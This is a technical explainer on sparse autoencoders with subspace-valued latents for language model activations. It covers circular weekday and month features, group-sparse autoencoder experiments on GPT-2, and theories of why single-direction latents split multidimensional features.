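# Sparse autoencoders with subspace-valued latents for language model activations

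## Ordinary sparse autoencoders, circular features and subspace latents

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, such as a language or a topic. Sparse autoencoders are a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. The method assumes that each thing a model represents occupies a single direction, which has looked doubtful since 2024. For example, several language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which requires at least two dimensions.

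Sparse autoencoders with subspace-valued latents drop the assumption. Each item in their list is a small subspace with several directions, and it switches on or off as a whole. The first attempts date from 2024 and used the language model GPT-2. More elaborate designs followed in 2026.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it carries a vector from layer to layer, and every layer reads this vector and adds to it. Researchers call the vector the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token is an activation. An activation has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small and 4,096 in Mistral-7B. A single number is seldom interpretable by itself. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model stores far more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, and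 only a few features are active on any token. If this is right, a method that breaks activations into sparse sums of directions should be able to recover the features' directions.

The ordinary design has two parts. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of numbers $z$, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

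$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, and the matching entry of $z$ is how much of that direction to add. Together they form a scalar latent. There are many more latents than dimensions, typically about 25,000 for GPT-2's 768 dimensions.

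Training minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$. The squared error penalises poor reconstruction. The L1 term, which is the sum of the activations, is a proxy for the number of active latents, since the count itself has zero gradient almost everywhere. The decoder columns must have length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the columns to match.

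The L1 penalty makes a latent's value too low even when it is the right latent. If a single direction is present with strength $t$, the loss $(t - z)^2 + \lambda z$ is smallest at $z = t - \lambda/2$. Gao and colleagues avoid this with TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the squared error alone, and the experimenter chooses the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a suitable $\lambda$. At equal sparsity, TopK reconstructed better than the ReLU version, and the gap grew with scale.

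The activations are non-negative under the L1 design, and almost always so under TopK. Reconstructions therefore lie in a cone, as Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, because a latent can add its direction but never subtract it. This restriction matters a good deal for a circular feature, though not for one that is simply present or absent.

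### Circles for days, months and years

The best-known evidence for circles comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They first had to say what a multidimensional feature is, because anyone can staple two unrelated one-dimensional features together and call the result a plane. They define a feature as a function from some set of inputs to a vector of $d_f$ numbers. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that meet either of two conditions:

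- The parts are statistically independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. Latitude and longitude may be an example.
- The distribution is a mixture of non-overlapping pieces, one of which has fewer dimensions. A code that gives each breed of dog its own axis is an example, because only one axis is in use at a time.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into statistically independent parts or into a mixture with a lower-dimensional component. Points spread uniformly around a circle meet this definition. However the axes are turned, the two coordinates are dependent, because knowing one limits the other to at most two values. The circle also has no lower-dimensional component, because no straight line contains more than two of its points.

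Real data never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues turned the conditions into scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that a linear projection can put in a narrow band around zero. A good candidate for an irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

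Engels and colleagues used ordinary sparse autoencoders to find candidates. They reasoned that a sparsity penalty discourages the autoencoder from covering a plane with two latents that are always on together, so it will learn many latents whose directions lie close together in that plane. These directions have high cosine similarity, so a clustering algorithm can group them. For each cluster, they ran activations through the autoencoder, switched off every latent outside the cluster, and examined the principal components of the resulting reconstructions, which are the directions of greatest variation.

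In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, they sorted roughly 25,000 published latents into 1,000 clusters and inspected about half by eye. Three clusters showed circles, one each for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, all in order. These clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th of the 1,000 on the product of the two scores. For layer 8 of Mistral-7B, they trained 65,536 latents themselves, found about 2,700 clusters and inspected about 2,000. They saw circles for days and months but not for years. Mistral's circles also included some other tokens, such as "winter" tokens between December and January.

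Two details of this result matter for later designs. First, the circles usually appear in the second and third principal components. The first component tracks intensity, which sets the radius of the circle, so the full shape is closer to a cone and spans three dimensions. Second, the search found few circular features, and Engels and colleagues say they do not know why. Perhaps few exist, or perhaps the search missed them. Bhalla and colleagues find that similarity between directions is not always enough to pick out curved structures, which gives some reason to suspect the search, so the number found is best read as a lower bound.

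### Whether the models use the circles

A shape in the activations could be a by-product that the model does not use. To test this, Engels and colleagues used prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", with 49 combinations for weekdays and 144 for months. Mistral-7B answered 31 and 125 correctly, and Meta's Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, which is about what guessing would give. The causal evidence is therefore limited to Mistral and Llama, although much of the later work on subspace latents relies on GPT-2, which also has the circles.

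The intervention changes the activation at the day or month token. The experimenters fit a linear map from the top five principal components to a unit circle, with day $\alpha$ meant to land at $(\cos 2\pi\alpha/7,\ \sin 2\pi\alpha/7)$. They overwrite the point with the ideal position of a different day, replace everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts, and check whether the answer changes to match the new day. In early layers this worked almost as well as copying in the whole layer's activations from a prompt that contained the other day. When they moved the point across the whole disc in Mistral, the answer depended on the angle.

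They repeated the weekday test in Mistral using the plane found by clustering the autoencoder's latents. The measure was the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one, so lower is better. At layer 8, the clustered plane scored −2.01, against −2.58 for a plane fitted directly to the prompts. At layer 6, the same clustered plane scored −2.32, while the directly fitted plane scored 0.029, which is no effect. Clustering ordinary latents had therefore found a plane that the model uses, and this plane was more robust to the change of layer than the fitted one.

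Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied only Llama-3.1-8B and found that it does calendar arithmetic with the same machinery it uses for plain addition, rather than by rotating around the calendar circle. For "six months after August", the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 at layer 18, and later layers convert 14 to February. When they transplanted the internal result of "6+8=" into an unrelated month prompt, the model tended to answer February. The weekday and month circles are present at the input token throughout, but at the final token, where the sum happens, they appear only around layers 22 to 25. This fits the earlier interventions, which changed the input to the sum. The model seems to use the circle to store a day or month and something else to do the adding.

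Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, dispute that the weekday circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues had reported that "very early on Monday" shifts the representation towards Sunday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues reproduce the shift, but find that it is at most 6.3 degrees for explicit clock times, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shift the representation about as much. Pushing Llama-3.1-8B halfway to the next day along the circle changed the hour it predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. In tens of thousands of excerpts of web text, after they subtracted the shift that context gives to all seven days, the activations formed seven clusters with few activations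 between them.

On this evidence, the weekday feature is more like the dog-breed example than the picture of a ring suggests. Because the seven days form tight clusters, a strict reader of the 2024 definition could call the feature a mixture. Gupta and colleagues do not dispute that the days lie in calendar order around a circle in a plane, and a point in a plane still takes two coordinates. Whether that justifies a new kind of latent depends on what the latent is meant to show, as the worked example below illustrates.

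### The subspace latent in formulas

A subspace latent has a block of encoder rows and a block of decoder columns where a scalar latent has one of each. The version in Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, is typical. Their design goes by the name SASA. There are $K$ groups, each of width $r$, and activations have $d$ dimensions. Leaving out the biases, group $k$ first computes $r$ numbers:

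$$p_k = E_k x, \qquad E_k \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times d}$$

A gate then compares the groups by their norms, meaning the Euclidean lengths $\|p_k\|_2$, and keeps the $s$ largest:

$$a_k = \begin{cases} p_k & \text{if } \|p_k\|_2 \text{ is among the } s \text{ largest} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reconstruction is the sum of what the surviving groups contribute:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} D_k a_k, \qquad D_k \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r}$$

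Most other designs vary the gate or add a penalty to the loss, and the earliest group-sparse training on GPT-2 used the same basic parts. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) call a group a block and write $b$ for its width. With $r = 1$, the formulas reduce to a TopK autoencoder that ranks latents by absolute value.

The ReLU is omitted so that the coordinates inside a group can be negative and an active group can reach every point of its subspace. Fel and colleagues note that a ReLU would confine each block to a cone. Sparsity applies only to the choice of groups, so the position inside an active group is free. The norm of $a_k$ is read as how strongly the feature is present, and its direction as which version of the feature it is.

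### Why single coordinates have no fixed meaning

Take any rotation or reflection $Q$ of the $r$ coordinates, so that $Q^\top Q = I$. Replace the encoder block $E_k$ with $QE_k$ and the decoder block $D_k$ with $D_kQ^\top$. The group now computes $Qp_k$ in place of $p_k$. Its norm is unchanged,

$$\|Qp_k\|_2 = \sqrt{p_k^\top Q^\top Q\, p_k} = \|p_k\|_2,$$

so the gate selects the same groups as before. The contribution to the reconstruction is unchanged too:

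$$(D_kQ^\top)(Qp_k) = D_k p_k$$

Rotating the coordinates within each group, and adjusting the encoder and decoder to match, can change every number in the code without changing the autoencoder's output on any input. A group's third coordinate is therefore an arbitrary result of training in a way that the group itself is not. Ordinary scalar latents can't be rotated like this because the ReLU removes negative activations. If two latents have activations 0.6 and 0.8, a quarter turn makes these −0.8 and 0.6, and the ReLU sets the −0.8 to zero.

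In practice, this argument needs a small qualification, because Dalili and Mahdavi hold each decoder column at length one during training. A rotation is guaranteed to preserve those lengths only if the columns within the group are perpendicular. The constraint can therefore rule out some of the equivalent bases, but that is no reason to think the remaining ones are meaningful.

To interpret a group, Fel and colleagues apply principal component analysis to its contributions $D_k a_k$ over many inputs. The resulting axes do not depend on the basis learned in training. They are ordered by how much the contributions vary along them, but any given axis may not match a human concept.

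### A circle coded four ways

If the seven weekdays lie on a unit circle in a plane, with Monday at angle 0 and each following day about 51 degrees further round, the day at angle $\theta$ is the point $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. Two perpendicular directions reproduce this point exactly if their coefficients may be negative. Wednesday, at 103 degrees, has coefficients −0.22 and 0.97.

Scalar latents with a ReLU cannot output the negative value −0.22, so they need a separate latent for each direction along each axis, four in total (right, left, up and down). Wednesday then activates "left" at 0.22 and "up" at 0.97. Without bias terms, four is the minimum. Each ReLU creates a crease in the reconstruction along the line where it switches on, and only another latent that switches on from the other side of the same line can cancel it. Reconstructing a plane requires two such pairs.

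The "up" latent is active on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, and the "right" latent on Sunday, Monday and Tuesday. None of the four latents is active on all seven days, so none looks like a weekday latent to someone inspecting them one at a time.

With a decoder bias, an autoencoder can represent a circle with only two latents. Engels and colleagues trained one that did this by using the bias to shift the circle, which left both latents active at every point. Given ten latents, the autoencoder spread their directions around the circle. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained versions with 4, 8 and 24 latents under an L1 penalty and found that the loss kept falling slightly as more latents divided the circle into smaller arcs. Extra latents help because they reduce the L1 penalty. Halfway between "right"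 and "up", the penalty is 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 with four latents, but would be 1 with a latent pointing in that direction. Later proofs make this explanation of splitting precise.

A subspace latent of width two has the two perpendicular directions as its decoder block and $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ as its activations. The activation vector has norm 1 for every day, so the latent is equally active for all of them and serves as a single weekday latent, while the angle $\theta$ gives the day.

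| Code for the weekday circle | Decoder columns | Most numbers in use at once | One unit responds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two signed directions | 2 | 2 | Position along one axis |
| Four non-negative scalar latents | 4 | 2 | Three or four neighbouring days |
| Seven scalar latents, one per day | 7 | 1 | One day |
| One subspace latent of width two | 2 | 2 | All seven days |

The row with seven scalar latents is the strongest alternative to a subspace latent. If Gupta and colleagues are right that weekdays are seven separate states, one latent per day reconstructs them with a single active number, and each latent has an obvious name. But separate latents don't show that the seven days belong together or what order they come in, so someone would have to recover this afterwards by clustering. A subspace latent keeps this information but needs one more active number. The case for subspace latents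 is stronger for quantities that vary continuously. The example is also simplified, since the cone that Engels and colleagues found has intensity as a third dimension and would need a subspace latent of width three.

### Budgets and reconstruction scores

Comparisons between the two kinds of autoencoder hold two quantities fixed. The first is dictionary size, the number of decoder columns. An autoencoder with scalar latents has one column per latent, and one with $K$ subspace latents of width $r$ has $K \times r$ columns. Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 model has 4,096 groups of width six, or 24,576 columns, and they compare it with ordinary autoencoders of 24,576 latents. The grouped model has a sixth as many units that can switch on separately.

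The second quantity is L0, the number of activations allowed to be non-zero on a token. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines it for ordinary autoencoders as the average number of active features per input. For subspace latents, L0 is the number of active groups times their width, $s \times r$, so 20 active groups of width six give an L0 of 120.

Equal L0 constrains the grouped model more than the ordinary autoencoder. A feature that needs only one direction still uses six of the 120 active coefficients if it is in a group of width six. The ordinary autoencoder can also use any 120 of its 24,576 latents, while the grouped one selects 20 of 4,096 groups and uses every column in them. Fel and colleagues measure this freedom by the number of bits needed to specify the active set. At these settings, their formula gives about 1,090 bits for the ordinary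 autoencoder and about 180 for the grouped one. This difference alone should let the ordinary autoencoder reconstruct somewhat better at equal L0.

Two scores measure how good a reconstruction is. Explained variance compares the squared error with the error of always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\sum \|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

An explained variance of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than using the average activation every time. The measure weights all variation equally, whether or not the model uses it.

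The CE score measures the effect on the model itself. The experimenter runs the language model with reconstructions in place of the original activations and records its cross-entropy loss, the standard measure of error in predicting the next token. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for sparse autoencoders, calls the score "loss recovered" and gives it as

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

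where $H^*$ is the loss with reconstructions, $H_{\text{orig}}$ the loss with the original activations, and $H_0$ the loss with the activations set to zero. If the original loss were 3.0, the zeroed loss 11.0 and the loss with reconstructions 3.08, the score would be 99%.

High CE scores are easier to get than they look because the baseline, zeroing the residual stream, damages the model so much that almost any reconstruction seems good by comparison. Gao and colleagues' autoencoder with 16 million latents scored 98.2% on GPT-4, yet GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Near the top of the scale, a difference of one percentage point can therefore reflect a large difference in how well the model predicts text.

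Neither score measures whether the latents are meaningful. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent could reconstruct activations perfectly by keeping a latent for every possible direction, but would explain nothing. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found a milder version of this problem on artificial data, where the true features are known. Autoencoders that choose latents by matching pursuit, a step-by-step search, explained the most variance but recovered the true features poorly. Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size, had poor explained variance but were the best at recovering the true features.

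## The first group-sparse autoencoders on GPT-2, 2024 to 2025

Engels and colleagues found their circles by clustering latents after training. In the summer of 2024, Josh Engels, Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann worked on a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that learns multidimensional features directly. They spent about three months on it, did not find the results compelling, and moved on without publishing. Engels wrote the project up in 2025 as *Negative Results on Group SAEs*, after several researchers had shown interest in the idea.

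### A penalty on group norms

The team kept the ordinary design, ReLU included, and changed the sparsity penalty. They split the latents into groups of equal size, and training then minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{g} \|z_g\|_2$$

where $z_g$ is the list of activations in group $g$. The penalty takes the L2 norm inside each group and adds up the results, so it goes by the name L1/L2 norm. With groups of one, it is the L1 penalty again.

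Suppose two latents have activations 3 and 4. They add 3 + 4 = 7 to the training penalty if they are in different groups, but only $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$ if they are in the same group. The penalty is therefore lower when latents that are often active together share a group.

The L2 norm does not encourage sparsity inside a group, as *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity* (2011) notes, but the sum over groups does encourage sparsity across groups. The penalty's gradient pushes an activation $z_1$ down with force $\lambda z_1 / \|z_g\|_2$, which approaches zero as $z_1$ does if another member of the group is still active. Under the L1 penalty, the force stays at $\lambda$ until $z_1$ reaches zero. Groups therefore tend to switch off as wholes, but no gate enforces this, and the ReLU can still set one member to zero while another stays active.

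Group-sparse autoencoders already existed outside language models. Theodosis, Tankala and colleagues (2021), in *On the convergence of group-sparse autoencoders*, built the same preference into the encoder, which shortens each group's vector by a fixed amount, or sets it to zero if it is shorter than that amount. They trained one without labels on images of handwritten digits, using ten groups of 16 latents, and the groups came to resemble the ten digits. A standard clustering algorithm sorted the resulting codes by digit with 74.5% accuracy, compared with 54.1% for codes from an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

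That was an easier problem than a language model, because the experimenters knew how many groups to use. Their simulations were also fairly easy, with 500 groups of two columns in 950 dimensions and three groups active at a time. There were barely more columns than dimensions, so the groups had to share little space. Theodosis and colleagues also proved that training converges to near the true dictionary, but the proof assumes that the columns within each group are perpendicular and that training starts close to the true grouping. Engels and his collaborators had trouble with both conditions.

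### Synthetic circles

They began with artificial data, where they knew the right answer: 1,600 circles in a 200-dimensional space. Each circle came from two random unit vectors $a$ and $b$, with points at $a\cos\theta + b\sin\theta$. The circles are actually ellipses, because two random vectors are only nearly perpendicular. To make a data point, they included each circle with probability 1/100, picked a random point on each one included, and added the points together, so 16 circles were active on average. The 1,600 planes would need 3,200 dimensions to avoid overlapping, so this data had far more superposition than the 2021 simulations.

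The baselines were two ordinary autoencoders with 12,800 and 25,600 latents, or eight and sixteen per circle. Both found the circles, in that their decoder vectors lost less than 1% of their length when projected into the nearest circle's plane. About the right number of latents were active, but the reconstructions recovered only around half of the variance. The larger autoencoder learned about twice as many vectors per plane, so its extra latents split the same circles more finely. Engels took the minimum of four non-negative latents per plane as the target for a good grouped design.

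The first grouped autoencoder, with groups of two, correctly placed both members of a group in the plane of the same circle. But the two members were copies of the same vector, so they spanned only a line in that plane.

The penalty itself rewards this. Suppose a direction is present with strength $x$. A single latent represents it with activation $x$, and the group's norm is $x$. Two identical latents can share the work with activations of $x/2$ each. The reconstruction is exactly the same, but the norm is now

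$$\sqrt{\left(\tfrac{x}{2}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{x}{2}\right)^2} = \frac{x}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71x$$

Copying a column saves 29% of the penalty without expanding what the group can represent. In a group of width $r$, making all the columns identical would reduce the penalty to $x/\sqrt{r}$, so the incentive to copy grows with width. The L1 penalty creates no such incentive, because $x/2 + x/2$ is still $x$. Theodosis and colleagues' proof avoids the problem by assuming that the columns are perpendicular, so they cannot be copies of each other.

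The team fixed it with another term in the loss. For every pair of decoder vectors in the same group, they took the dot product, applied a ReLU, and added the result:

$$\sum_{g} \sum_{\substack{i,j \in g \\ i \neq j}} \mathrm{ReLU}(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

Copies have a dot product of one and incur the full penalty, while vectors at 90 degrees or more incur none. The penalty worked well, and the vectors in each group became perpendicular.

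The second problem was that training still assigned several groups to each plane, much as an ordinary autoencoder assigns it several latents. The team never really solved this, and Engels does not give a reason, but the arithmetic of the penalty suggests one. With non-negative activations, two perpendicular vectors reach only the quarter of the plane between them. The target of four latents per plane therefore already meant two groups, so even perfect training could not have put a whole circle in a single group.

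Using more than two groups also lowers the penalty. Suppose one group holds "right" and "up" and the other holds "left" and "down". A point on the unit circle halfway between right and up has a penalty of 1, because both of its active latents are in one group. A point halfway between up and left uses one latent from each group, so its penalty is 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41. With four groups, one for each quarter of the plane, every point on the circle has a penalty of 1. Ordinary sparse autoencoders split a circle among many latents for much the same reason, so the new penalty weakened the incentive to split but did not remove it.

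### GPT-2 layer 7

The team next trained grouped autoencoders on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, where the calendar circles had been found. At equal sparsity, they had slightly higher explained variance and CE score than an ordinary ReLU autoencoder. Engels was unsure whether to expect or even want this improvement, and pointed out that ReLU autoencoders were by then far from the best available.

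This comparison is more even than one between an ordinary autoencoder and a design with a hard gate, because a group here can have one latent active and the other at zero. A feature that needs only one direction therefore does not have to use two. The gain may also come from reduced shrinkage. If both latents in a group are active, the group penalty shortens their joint vector by $\lambda/2$. The L1 penalty reduces each latent by $\lambda/2$, which shortens the vector by up to 1.41 times as much.

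The results from other kinds of autoencoder fit this explanation. The team also tried grouped versions of TopK and of gated autoencoders, which use a separate pathway to decide which latents are active. Both designs already avoid most of the shrinkage, and grouping did not bring the same improvement in explained variance to either. The TopK version seemed to work especially badly. The team did not investigate why, so this is weak evidence against TopK gating in general. Dalili and Mahdavi also later trained SASA, which has this kind of gate, on the same layer.

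A small gain in explained variance would have meant little anyway, because much of the variance in GPT-2's activations is easy to capture. In a separate forum comment, Engels reports testing k-means clustering, which replaces each activation with the nearest of a fixed set of points. With 3,072 points, it recovered about 87% of the variance, compared with about 95% for a sparse autoencoder with 32 active latents.

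In many of the groups, the two latents had a very high Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both are active divided by the number on which at least one is. The penalty rewards this similarity, so the result mainly confirms that training reduced the penalty. Even two separate one-dimensional features that tend to occur together would score highly, and two copies of one feature would score 1.

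The highest cosine similarities between latents were lower than before, which was some evidence of reduced feature splitting. Engels gave this little weight because the dictionary also contained many duplicated features.

The more direct test was to plot the activations in each group's plane. Some planes were somewhat interpretable, but none had very interesting multidimensional structure. The method was meant to make clustering unnecessary, but Engels thought that clustering an ordinary autoencoder's latents would probably have found the same examples.

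### The months test

The calendar circles were already known, so they could serve as a check. Engels took sentences ending in the name of a month from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and recorded the layer 7 activations. He picked the 25 latents that responded most on these sentences and rebuilt the activations from those alone. A circle appeared in the third and fourth principal components of the rebuilt activations for both the grouped autoencoder and an ordinary one.

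The two autoencoders divided the circle differently. Most of the ordinary latents were active on a single month, and their directions closely matched that month's cluster of activations. Many of the grouped latents were active on several neighbouring months and matched individual months less closely. Engels suggested that the grouped latents might be learning the plane itself. That would be some progress, although it makes each latent harder to name on its own.

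About half of the 25 grouped latents shared a group with another of the 25. In a dictionary of 10,000 latents paired at random, a set of 25 would contain even one such pair only about 3% of the time, so the penalty had clearly put some of the month latents together.

The grouped autoencoder had no single group for the months, though, or for the weekdays. If 12 of the 25 month latents form six pairs and the other 13 have partners outside the 25, the months are spread over about 19 groups. That number depends partly on the choice to look at exactly 25 latents, and a few groups may account for most of the month plane. Still, Engels found that both autoencoders needed many latents to span the month plane, and the same was true of the weekdays.

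### Attempts to learn the groups

In all these experiments, the team fixed the groups before training. Engels came to see this as a problem because some features may need more than two dimensions, and most may need only one. A latent may also belong in more than one group, since the weekdays vary along principal components other than the two that contain the circle. The older literature has some precedent for overlapping groups, as the L1/L2 norm remains a valid penalty for them.

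The most serious difficulty is that training cannot repair a wrong grouping. The loss is lower when two related latents share a group, but a latent's group is set by its position in a list, so there is no gradient to move it to another group. To trade places, two latents in different groups would each have to turn gradually into the other. Halfway through, they would represent neither feature well, so the loss would have to rise before it could fall.

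Engels tested this on the synthetic data. He shuffled all the vectors of a trained autoencoder so that the groups were wrong, then resumed training. The autoencoder did not recover the correct groups. He suspected that the earlier synthetic runs had succeeded only because the data was simple enough for related latents to start out together, and he saw less reason to expect this with real text. Theodosis and colleagues had likewise started their simulations from a perturbed copy of the true dictionary, partly to keep the columns in order.

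The team had several ideas for letting the groups change:

- Reassign latents to groups every so often according to their Jaccard similarity. Engels thought this simple approach worth trying, but the team never did.
- Treat any run of consecutive active latents in the list as a group, so that groups can vary in size from token to token. This was Brinkmann's idea. Engels believed that Brinkmann had tried it and that it was not particularly promising.
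- Use a softer version of the same rule, in which two active latents count as more closely grouped the nearer they are in the list.
- Give each latent a learned position in a separate space of one or two dimensions, and treat latents as grouped when their positions are close.

Engels pursued the last idea furthest. It needs a force that pushes latents apart, because otherwise they would all collapse into one group. Calculating that force for every latent takes a lot of compute. It takes less in one dimension, where nearby points are easy to find, but points on a line can't easily move past each other.

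He first tried the method without an autoencoder. The task was to place items in a plane, given only examples of which items occur together. The loss pulled items from the same example to within a distance of 0.1 and pushed all others at least 1 away. With 100 items and only one pair present at a time, the method found the pairs easily.

The method did less well when each pair appeared independently with probability 0.1, so that unrelated pairs sometimes appeared together. True partners still ended up close to each other, but the points as a whole formed a ring because these chance co-occurrences kept pulling unrelated pairs together. Using more than two dimensions did not seem to help. This version is closer to real activations, in which many unrelated features are active on every token, but it is still an easy case, since an item's partner was always present with it and any other item was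 present only a tenth of the time. Engels reports no autoencoder trained with groups learned in this way.

### Doubts about the approach

Looking back, Engels questioned whether dictionary learning is the right tool. His example is GPT-2's embedding, the table that gives each token its starting vector. An autoencoder with one latent per token can reconstruct the embedding perfectly with a single active latent. But the embedding probably contains many more multidimensional structures than there are tokens, among them a rough circle for the days of the week. The one-latent-per-token solution is already perfect and as sparse as possible, so representing these structures would not improve it. If the same is true deeper in the model, no grouping penalty will be enough to make an autoencoder find them.

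Riggs favoured an approach based on circuits, the chains of components through which a model computes something. This approach could look for the structures that later layers use. Riggs had some results along these lines, but Engels did not feel able to describe them so long afterwards.

Success was also hard to measure. A group of related latents may be a true multidimensional feature or just a set of one-dimensional features that occur together, and the calendar circles were among the few cases where anyone knew the answer. Clustering and Matryoshka autoencoders were also strong alternatives to the approach. *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* addresses feature splitting without groups by using nested dictionaries, in which the first latents have to reconstruct activations without the rest. This discourages a broad feature such as "female names" from splitting into many narrow ones.

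Engels thought there might still be a good idea in the area, but would not recommend it to anyone without an intuition for where to look. He called the results negative mainly because they did not seem to accomplish anything useful. That is fair for what the team tried, which was mostly pairs of non-negative latents in fixed groups, tested on one layer of a small model. The results are weaker evidence about wider groups, signed activations or a gate that acts on whole groups.

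Two people who replied to the post had considered similar ideas. One had concluded that compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, was a poor fit for the problem, but had no complete argument for this. The other had tried using group sparsity to find hierarchies of features and had also struggled to make it work on toy data, though without trying extensively. This commenter remained more hopeful than Engels because group sparsity has a long record in sparse coding. They suggested learning one direction for the whole group and removing it from each member, so that what the members share gets its own latent.

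## Why single-direction latents break up a multidimensional feature

Engels and his collaborators saw ordinary autoencoders divide each circle among many latents. Their group penalty reduced this splitting only a little, and they had no general explanation for it. Three papers from 2025 and 2026 offer partial explanations. These papers revived interest in subspace latents because they attribute the splitting to the geometry of sparse codes and the training loss rather than to badly tuned training.

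### Common manifolds and rare features

A feature manifold is the curved shape, such as a circle, that a multidimensional feature forms in the activations. Michaud and colleagues asked how a few common manifolds would affect the rest of a dictionary. Using more latents to divide a circle into smaller arcs lowers the training loss slightly, but leaves fewer latents for rarer features.

They treated training as a problem of sharing out $N$ latents. Feature $i$ is present on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, and its loss when $n_i$ latents represent it is $L_i(n_i)$. The best dictionary then minimises

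$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

This simple sum requires each latent to represent only one feature and the features to lie in perpendicular subspaces. Real models violate both conditions, but Michaud and colleagues assume them for convenience.

If every feature is either present or absent, each needs only one latent, and an autoencoder with $N$ latents does best by representing the $N$ most common features. But if a feature is a manifold, giving it more latents can keep reducing the loss, which leaves fewer for other features. In one model, the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a manifold with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$. When $\alpha$ is less than $\beta$, the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$. When $\beta$ is less than $\alpha$, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$.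 With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so ten times as many latents find only about five times as many features.

A single manifold can take up most of an autoencoder's latents. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature needed one latent. An autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. The $n$th latent on the manifold lowers the loss in proportion to $\beta n^{-(1+\beta)}$, and a latent for the $i$th feature lowers it in proportion to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. At the best allocation these gains are equal. With the simulation's values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, that allocation puts about 97 million latents on the manifold and 2.9 million on the other features.

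Whether real autoencoders behave like this depends on two unknown numbers. To estimate $\alpha$, Michaud and colleagues looked at how often latents fire in Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. On log-log axes, firing rate fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, which they read as an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ negative and put these autoencoders in the harmless regime. In any case, the firing rates of latents are a poor guide to the frequencies of features, because splitting changes the firing rates.

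To estimate $\beta$, they trained autoencoders on artificial manifolds. On hollow spheres of higher dimension, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, and the 0.05 above is roughly what they measured for spheres of six to eight dimensions. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about $2d$ latents, where $d$ is the number of dimensions the feature spans. These latents form a basis with one positive and one negative latent per axis, or four latents for a circle. Real features probably vary in this way, since the calendar circles in GPT-2 change radius with intensity. Michaud and colleagues think this is probably the strongest argument against their own worry.

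The encoder is a likely reason for the early plateau. A latent needs a threshold to respond to only a narrow arc, and with a linear encoder the width of that arc depends on the radius. A latent with a threshold of 0.9 is active within 26 degrees of its direction at radius 1, within 63 degrees at radius 2, and never at radius 0.5. Narrow arcs therefore work poorly for a feature whose intensity varies.

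Language models also show little direct sign of extreme splitting. If thousands of latents shared one low-dimensional manifold, many would have a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction. Few latents did in sparse autoencoders trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Some of these autoencoders had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour at a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one that Michaud and colleagues examined closely, those neighbours were dead (never active in over 250 million tokens). An image model had more near-identical pairs, though these may simply be duplicates.

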